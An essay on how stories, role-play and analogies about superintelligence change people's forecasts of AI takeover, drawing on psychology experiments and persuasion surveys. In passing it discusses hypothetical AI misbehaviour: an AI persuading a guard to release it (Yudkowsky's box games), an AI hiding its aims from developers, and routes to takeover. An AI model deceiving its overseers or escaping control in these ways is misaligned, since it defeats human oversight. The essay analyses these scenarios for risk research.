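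*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models play simple games over many rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of these games, both players do well if they cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. GPT-4 was unusually unforgiving. If its partner cheated once, it never cooperated again, even when the partner went back to cooperating, whereas many people would have given the partner another chance.

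In the routing experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, people given the same warning as the AI agents took the road the agents avoided. This difference is even harder to guess by introspection.

These models learned from human writing, so they are probably closer to us than many possible minds would be. Imagining yourself in their place often gives roughly the right answer, as it did in the simulated crisis, but gets an important detail wrong. Newer models may also behave differently in all three experiments, and people won't automatically revise their sense of what it is like to be an AI when a company releases a new model.

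### From people to stranger minds

People will probably make larger errors in predicting a superintelligence than in predicting a spouse, because they start further from the truth and have less idea of how far to adjust. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises that role-players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. Students aren't much like Iraqi or Syrian officials, but nine out of ten groups still predicted the water dispute correctly. Like the officials, the students knew what it is to be proud or afraid of a war, but they may share none of this with an AI.

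People might also stop using themselves as the starting point. Epley and colleagues suggest that this happens with radically different groups, when people's own view seems irrelevant or they have a ready stereotype. For AI, the stereotype may come from films. The error would not be egocentric, but there is no reason to think it would be smaller.

People can also predict a mind without simulating it, as when they use chess ratings to predict who will win a game. If researchers learn how training shapes an AI's behaviour, they can use that knowledge to predict what it will do without asking what they would do in its place. But the knowledge may not apply to a system much more capable than its predecessors.

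A defender of the method can reply that it doesn't need accurate predictions, because it claims only that the AI could do at least as much as you could. On this view, the evidence about failed predictions is irrelevant.

The reply is weaker when the plan depends on other people, as an escape from the cell does. "I could persuade the guard" is a prediction about the guard, the same kind of judgement that the couples made badly. On average, they thought they had predicted about 14 of their partner's 20 answers correctly, but the actual number was about six. If people overrate their ability to read a guard in the same way, they will set the lower bound too high.

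Role-play is a partial remedy because another person plays the guard. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky played an AI talking by text to a human guard, and in some of these games the guard agreed to let it out. Such a success is stronger evidence than an imagined one because a real person gave in, although the guard in a game isn't protecting anything. A failure is weaker evidence, since a better persuader might have succeeded.

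People who design safeguards need more than a lower bound on what the AI could do. To decide which routes to monitor, they have to predict what it would do, and a lower bound doesn't help with that.

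## How these stories change people's beliefs

People who imagine being a superintelligence may predict badly what it would do, and the exercise can also change how likely they think it is that one will appear and do harm. Experiments have found that people often think an event more likely after they picture it, even though they learn nothing new about the world by doing so.

### Imagining an outcome and believing in it

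*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes two experiments with students. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better record. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the imagined outcome, which made no further difference.

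Carroll's explanation was the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Kitzmann and Mistele's *The Availability Heuristic* describes a later experiment by Schwarz and colleagues that complicates this explanation. People recalled either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six, apparently because the last few examples were hard to find. By the same logic, asking a sceptic for a dozen ways that AI could take over might leave them less worried than asking for three.

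*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed studies of this kind and proposed a different cause. To imagine or explain a possibility, people temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it fits what they know. Meanwhile they neglect the alternatives, so they become more confident in the possibility, and some of that confidence remains afterwards. The stories about superintelligence all require such an assumption. Before you can ask what you would do in the cell, you have to suppose that the AI exists, is far more able than its guards, and wants something they won't give it.

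If this is the cause, imagining a different outcome should help. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a test of this by Anderson from 1982. He showed people data on firefighters' attitudes to risk and their performance at work, and asked them to explain why the two went together, or why they didn't. Then he told them the data were made up. People who had written one explanation still believed in a stronger relationship than people who had written none. Writing a second explanation, for the opposite relationship, reduced the bias, but people still leaned towards whichever they had explained first.

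In Litchfield and Fan's own experiments, about thefts at a chain of burger restaurants, people who wrote several explanations were more willing to wait and gather information. But having several good explanations could also make them feel that they didn't need any more data.

Imagining detailed scenarios affects experts' beliefs too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for measuring how well political experts forecast, had some of them imagine detailed ways in which Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy. Beforehand, their probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Afterward, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, according to Econlib (2006). Dividing every answer by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, turning a 30% answer into 19%, for example. But this wouldn't restore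 the original forecast, because the exercise raised the probabilities of some outcomes more than others.

According to LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was larger for specialists than for well-informed amateurs, for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and for more detailed scenarios. It was also larger for "foxes", the open-minded forecasters who did best in Tetlock's other research, than for "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their earlier forecasts, while foxes moved towards the scenarios they had just imagined. Stories about an AI takeover may also have a large effect, since they are detailed and describe an enormous change, and many of their readers pride themselves on having an open mind.

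Tetlock also found that the exercise made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from two countries where events turned out to be fairly undramatic. If Canada had broken up, the exercise would have seemed to improve the forecasts, but probabilities that add up to 158% would still have been a mistake.

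### Five steps and twenty routes

Adding details to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to be true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher figure, although every future that fits the second description also fits the first.

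Suppose a story about an AI takeover has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the ones before it have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

A listener who agrees with every step may conclude that the story is about 80% likely, so a single detailed story can make people too worried.

It can also make them too calm, because there may be other ways for things to go wrong. Suppose there are twenty routes to disaster, each with only a 5% chance, and that they are independent, so that the failure of one tells us nothing about the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

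1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Critch has often seen the second mistake in about twelve years of explaining AI risk. He found that people tend to ask for a single story of how AI "goes off the rails". When he gives them one, they think of a way to prevent it and go back to believing there is no risk, until he tells them another. In the example above, completely blocking one route leaves nineteen, and the total falls only from 64% to 62%.

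One of his readers had a similar conversation with a friend. They got stuck on two possible safeguards: people are already suspicious of AI, and nobody needs to give it access to the physical world. They eventually agreed on why these might not be enough, but by then they were so deep in the details that the argument no longer made an impression.

The figure of 64% depends heavily on the assumption of independence, and this is where people who worry about AI and people who don't often disagree. All twenty routes might require the same thing, such as an AI that wants to take control and can hide this from its developers. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such an AI, and that each route would then succeed half the time. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now

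0.1 × (1 − 0.5²⁰) ≈ 10%

In this version, a listener who finds the right fix has good reason to relax. Preventing the AI from hiding its aims might block all twenty routes, whereas a better lock on one door would block only one. So when someone answers a story with a fix, it helps to ask how many other routes it would block.

If a sceptic estimates the probability of each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened, multiplying those estimates is valid only if the steps are independent. But an AI clever enough to manage the first step is probably clever enough to manage the next, so the steps are not independent.

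| Chances taken separately | If independent | If they succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 80%, all needed | 33% | 80% |
| Twenty routes at 5%, one is enough | 64% | 5% |

So the same correction raises the estimated probability of a single story and lowers that of the collection of stories. Someone who applies it to only one of the two calculations can shift the answer far toward the one they prefer.

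Sceptics often do the first sum informally. In a discussion under Scott Alexander's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), one reader listed five separate things that an AI built to make paperclips would have to work out for itself before it became dangerous. The reader dismissed the scenario as implausible because the AI would have to work out all five before anyone noticed. Another reader answered that people would build such a machine to think of things they hadn't, since they wouldn't need an AI that made paperclips only as human experts already do. If that is right, all five discoveries would come from the same ability.

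A forecast about Donald Trump shows how multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can mislead. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about an even chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. Yudkowsky calls this method the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown that he is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the remaining stages should rise. Trump won the nomination, and although one surprising result can't prove that 2% was wrong, the objection to the method doesn't depend on that result.

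### Takeover scenarios in print

Written scenarios need details to be readable, so they run into both problems. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, published the short story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" in 2022. He presented it as fiction grounded in current machine learning research and linked its technical steps to published papers. The links let a reader check that a technique exists and what it has done. But a paper about one technique doesn't establish how likely several are to be combined in one system. The story depends on that combination too, which a reader who sees a reference at every step can easily forget.

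Kokotajlo, Alexander and their co-authors made a stronger claim for *AI 2027*, the scenario that drew on tabletop exercises. They wanted it to be as accurate as possible and supported it with separate forecasts, extrapolated trends and comments from experts. They wrote two endings, and said they expected advanced AI, on average, somewhat later than in the story.

Ali Farhadi, who led the Allen Institute for AI, told The New York Times that the forecast did not seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. titotal, the physicist who had criticised the claim about the falling apple, went through the model behind the dates. One of its curves described the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and assumed that each doubling of this length would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time *T*, all the doublings together take

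*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10*T*

If the first doubling takes five months, the length of the tasks becomes infinite within 50 months, almost regardless of how long they are today. titotal objected that such an important assumption needed much better support than it had. This is a serious criticism of the model, but it doesn't show that the dates were wrong, and it doesn't affect the story's account of what people would do when AI became that capable.

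Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow their story about Sable, the fictional AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the future to an ice cube in hot water, which will melt even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. By this account, Sable's particular moves are only an example, and the prediction that humanity would lose rests on the book's other arguments.

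In his review of the book, Alexander complained that the story sounded like unnecessarily dramatic science fiction, partly because it needs a new technique that suddenly makes the AI much more capable. He was not a neutral judge, since he had helped write a rival scenario in which progress is more gradual. The philosopher William MacAskill also objected to the assumption of a sudden jump, and to how much the book relies on an analogy with evolution.

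Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a flaw in the Sable story rules out only one route to the outcome they predict. This is a fair reply, but it limits how much the story can support their argument. If the details don't matter to the conclusion, a reader who finds them frighteningly plausible has no more reason to accept the conclusion than before. The story gives the reader an example of what the argument means, but the reasons to believe it have to come from elsewhere.

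### What people have measured about AI risk

Critch's evidence for his slow-motion film is informal. He tried the speed argument on about 30 people and showed the film to about half of them. Everyone seemed more thoughtful after he compared humans to plants, and those who had seen the film spent considerably longer coming up with their own ideas about what might go wrong. Critch chose the people and judged their reactions himself, so we can't learn much more than this from the conversations.

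One of his readers asked whether the film moves people towards an accurate view of the risk or just persuades them. The film may lead viewers to forget how slowly physical processes run, and this reader suggested adding at least one concrete thing that a fast AI could do and humans couldn't. Another reader worried that the film makes people picture an AI as just a fast human, and would have preferred an example of how differently an AI might see the world.

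Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, ran a much larger test in 2016 on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, and reported it in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. He used the last digit of people's birth dates to assign them one of five essays. Four were about the dangers of AI, and the fifth, a control, was about whether we live in a simulation. About 70% of people said they had finished their essay.

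Their main answer, how concerned they were about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10, rose by an average of 0.5 points. All the essays about AI did better than the control, and the differences between them were too small to separate from chance. A month later about two thirds of the effect remained. Alexander also asked about separate parts of the argument:

| How likely (1–10) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
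| Human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI turns hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The essays emphasised different steps, so each might be expected to raise readers' answers most on the steps it emphasised. Alexander saw little sign of this, though the data were noisy. He suggested that people who became more worried in general might have raised their answers to everything. If so, the essays changed readers' overall attitude, and their answers about particular steps followed from it. This would be less reassuring than if readers had changed their minds about the step they had just read an argument for, because a mood would probably spread the same way.

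The result has other weaknesses. The participants already read a blog by someone who worried about AI, and one suggested that some of the increase might be politeness towards its author. By another reader's count, 3,627 people took part at first and 2,347 came back a month later, so about 35% dropped out. Alexander had let half the sample skip the first set of questions, in case people who remembered their answers felt they ought to raise them, but this made no difference.

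Later tests have been smaller or asked slightly different questions. In 2024 AI Impacts polled readers on ten arguments that AI could threaten humanity's existence, including one about speed and one that compares AI to a second intelligent species. Separating the arguments makes it easier to see which ones a person accepts, although an argument can be popular because it is easy to picture.

Noah Wilson, who hoped to build a mass movement for AI safety, tested four short texts on 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family. The texts took about three minutes to read, and 79% of people said they had become more concerned. One text used a role reversal by Ajeya Cotra that puts the reader on the weaker side. The reader imagines being an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates want to help the child, some want only the child's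 approval, and some want the company. The child can't tell them apart because the dishonest ones know what an eight-year-old wants to hear. After reading this text, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned.

A story about gradually losing control of AI got the highest average score for increased concern, 1.88, and an explanation of how AI pursues goals got the lowest, 1.24. With about 25 readers for each text, differences this large would appear by chance about 18% of the time. In this kind of analysis, the statistic Cohen's *f* measures how much the four texts differed from one another, so its value of 0.228 doesn't support Wilson's conclusion that reading had a moderate effect on concern. The study also had no control text, and Wilson asked readers whether their views had changed instead of measuring those views before and after.

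*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a better comparison. Each AI expert read one of four randomly assigned texts: Stuart Russell's summary of the danger, an older essay mostly about other technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that doesn't mention extinction. Including the magazine article lets researchers separate the effect of the argument from the effect of simply reading about AI. Only 21% of the 111 experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and those least concerned about AI knew least about such ideas. A story might give these experts an argument they had never heard.

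Familiarity and concern were also correlated among Alexander's readers, at 0.47. He pointed out that concern may lead people to become familiar with the subject, since they study a danger partly because they think it matters. Among the 38% of participants who knew only a little about the subject, concern rose by 0.8 points, which was not clearly different from the average.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) points out that few researchers have studied how audiences revise their views when they hear the arguments at length. It describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard science book talk in March 2026. Before and after the event, people answered questions about the risk, how confident they were, and how much priority the risk deserved. People who choose to attend such a talk are hardly typical, but asking the same people twice avoids one of the problems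 with Wilson's study.

Experiments on other distant dangers suggest that a story can affect feelings without affecting much else. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a randomised experiment on climate change, people read letters that an AI had written as someone living in the future. The letters increased readers' empathy but not their sense of personal connection to the problem, and did not consistently change their behaviour. A letter from a future child had little more effect than one from an unspecified future person. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports that personalised AI counterfactuals can make distant policy risks feel close, but a risk that feels closer is not necessarily more probable.

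None of the tests on AI risk compared essays arguing for the danger with equally good essays arguing against it. Alexander's control essay controlled for the effect of reading an essay, but it didn't argue against the danger. If the experiment had included Cegłowski's talk about Hawking's cat, and the talk had lowered people's concern by half a point, the result would have shown that readers tend to move towards whatever they have just read. To find out whether readers' beliefs become more accurate, researchers would have to use claims that can be settled, such as what an AI system will be able to do in a year, and see whose forecasts improve.

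### Fiction and analogy as evidence

Yudkowsky himself criticized reasoning from stories. In his 2007 essay "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", he objected to discussions of AI that begin with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He argued that a film's plot, unlike a historical case, never happened, and that its writers often chose it because it was exciting. People who say the film is only a starting point still adjust too little from it. They also spend their time on the possibility it shows, with no reason to choose that one over the others.

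He published "That Alien Message" a year later. The two are compatible if the story explains an argument that readers can check without it, as titotal did by calculating the pull between two apples. But readers sometimes confuse the story with the argument, and an invented detail can lead them to reject a sound argument as well as accept a bad one. In the discussion under Alexander's *AI Persuasion Experiment*, one person found it absurd to call a machine intelligent if all it wanted was paperclips, and another had to explain that the paperclips were only a simplified example.

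Analogies have a better claim to be evidence, because they start from something real. Matthew Barnett, who had argued with Kokotajlo about smallpox, objected in his 2024 essay "Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies" that people choose comparisons selectively and rarely argue in detail that the likeness should hold. Someone who compares AI to an invading alien expects conflict, while someone who compares it to a dog, which humans bred to be friendly, expects a companion. Both can point to real similarities, since an AI may think in unfamiliar ways and its developers also select it for how it behaves. To choose between the two comparisons, we would have to know how training shapes an AI's goals, and we would then hardly need either analogy.

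Barnett's title leaves room for analogies that illustrate a particular mechanism, and Cotra's eight-year-old may be one of these. It illustrates the claim that someone who can judge candidates only by how they behave in an interview can't tell a loyal one from a good actor. We can test this claim by changing details of the story. The problem gets easier if the child can read the candidates' private diaries or hire each one for a week in a pretend company. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems or run them in simulated environments are trying to do something similar.

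People may not be able to avoid analogies altogether. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, collected 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review, *AI is Like…*, and examined how they affect policy. Lawmakers who think of AI as a weapon will consider export controls, while those who think of it as a product will consider liability for defects. Maas wants people to notice which metaphor they are using and ask what it leaves out, but he doesn't recommend giving up metaphors. If a listener already thinks of AI as a tool, a story about an AI as a prisoner replaces one picture with another, and comparing the two may teach them more than either alone.

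The best reason for telling these stories is that people also wrongly ignore what they can't picture. The economist Thomas Schelling, writing in 1962 about the failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor, warned that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Kitzmann and Mistele quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied how people prepare for floods and found that the worst flood they had recently experienced seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. Nobody has experienced a superintelligence, so on Kates's account people would set that limit far too low.

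One of Critch's readers said they would have found the idea much harder to take seriously if they hadn't read so many science-fiction scenes in which a machine makes its decisions in milliseconds. Machines do make some decisions that fast, so in this case fiction had made a fact easier to think of.

Tetlock and Lebow, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts strongly committed to one theory of world politics were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone differently, when their theory already explained the actual outcome. A good story might at least get such people to consider another possibility. In Tetlock's scenario exercises, as LeCompte describes them, imagining other ways that past events could have gone made experts remember their own earlier forecasts somewhat more accurately, but it also left them with probabilities that again added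 up to far more than 100%.
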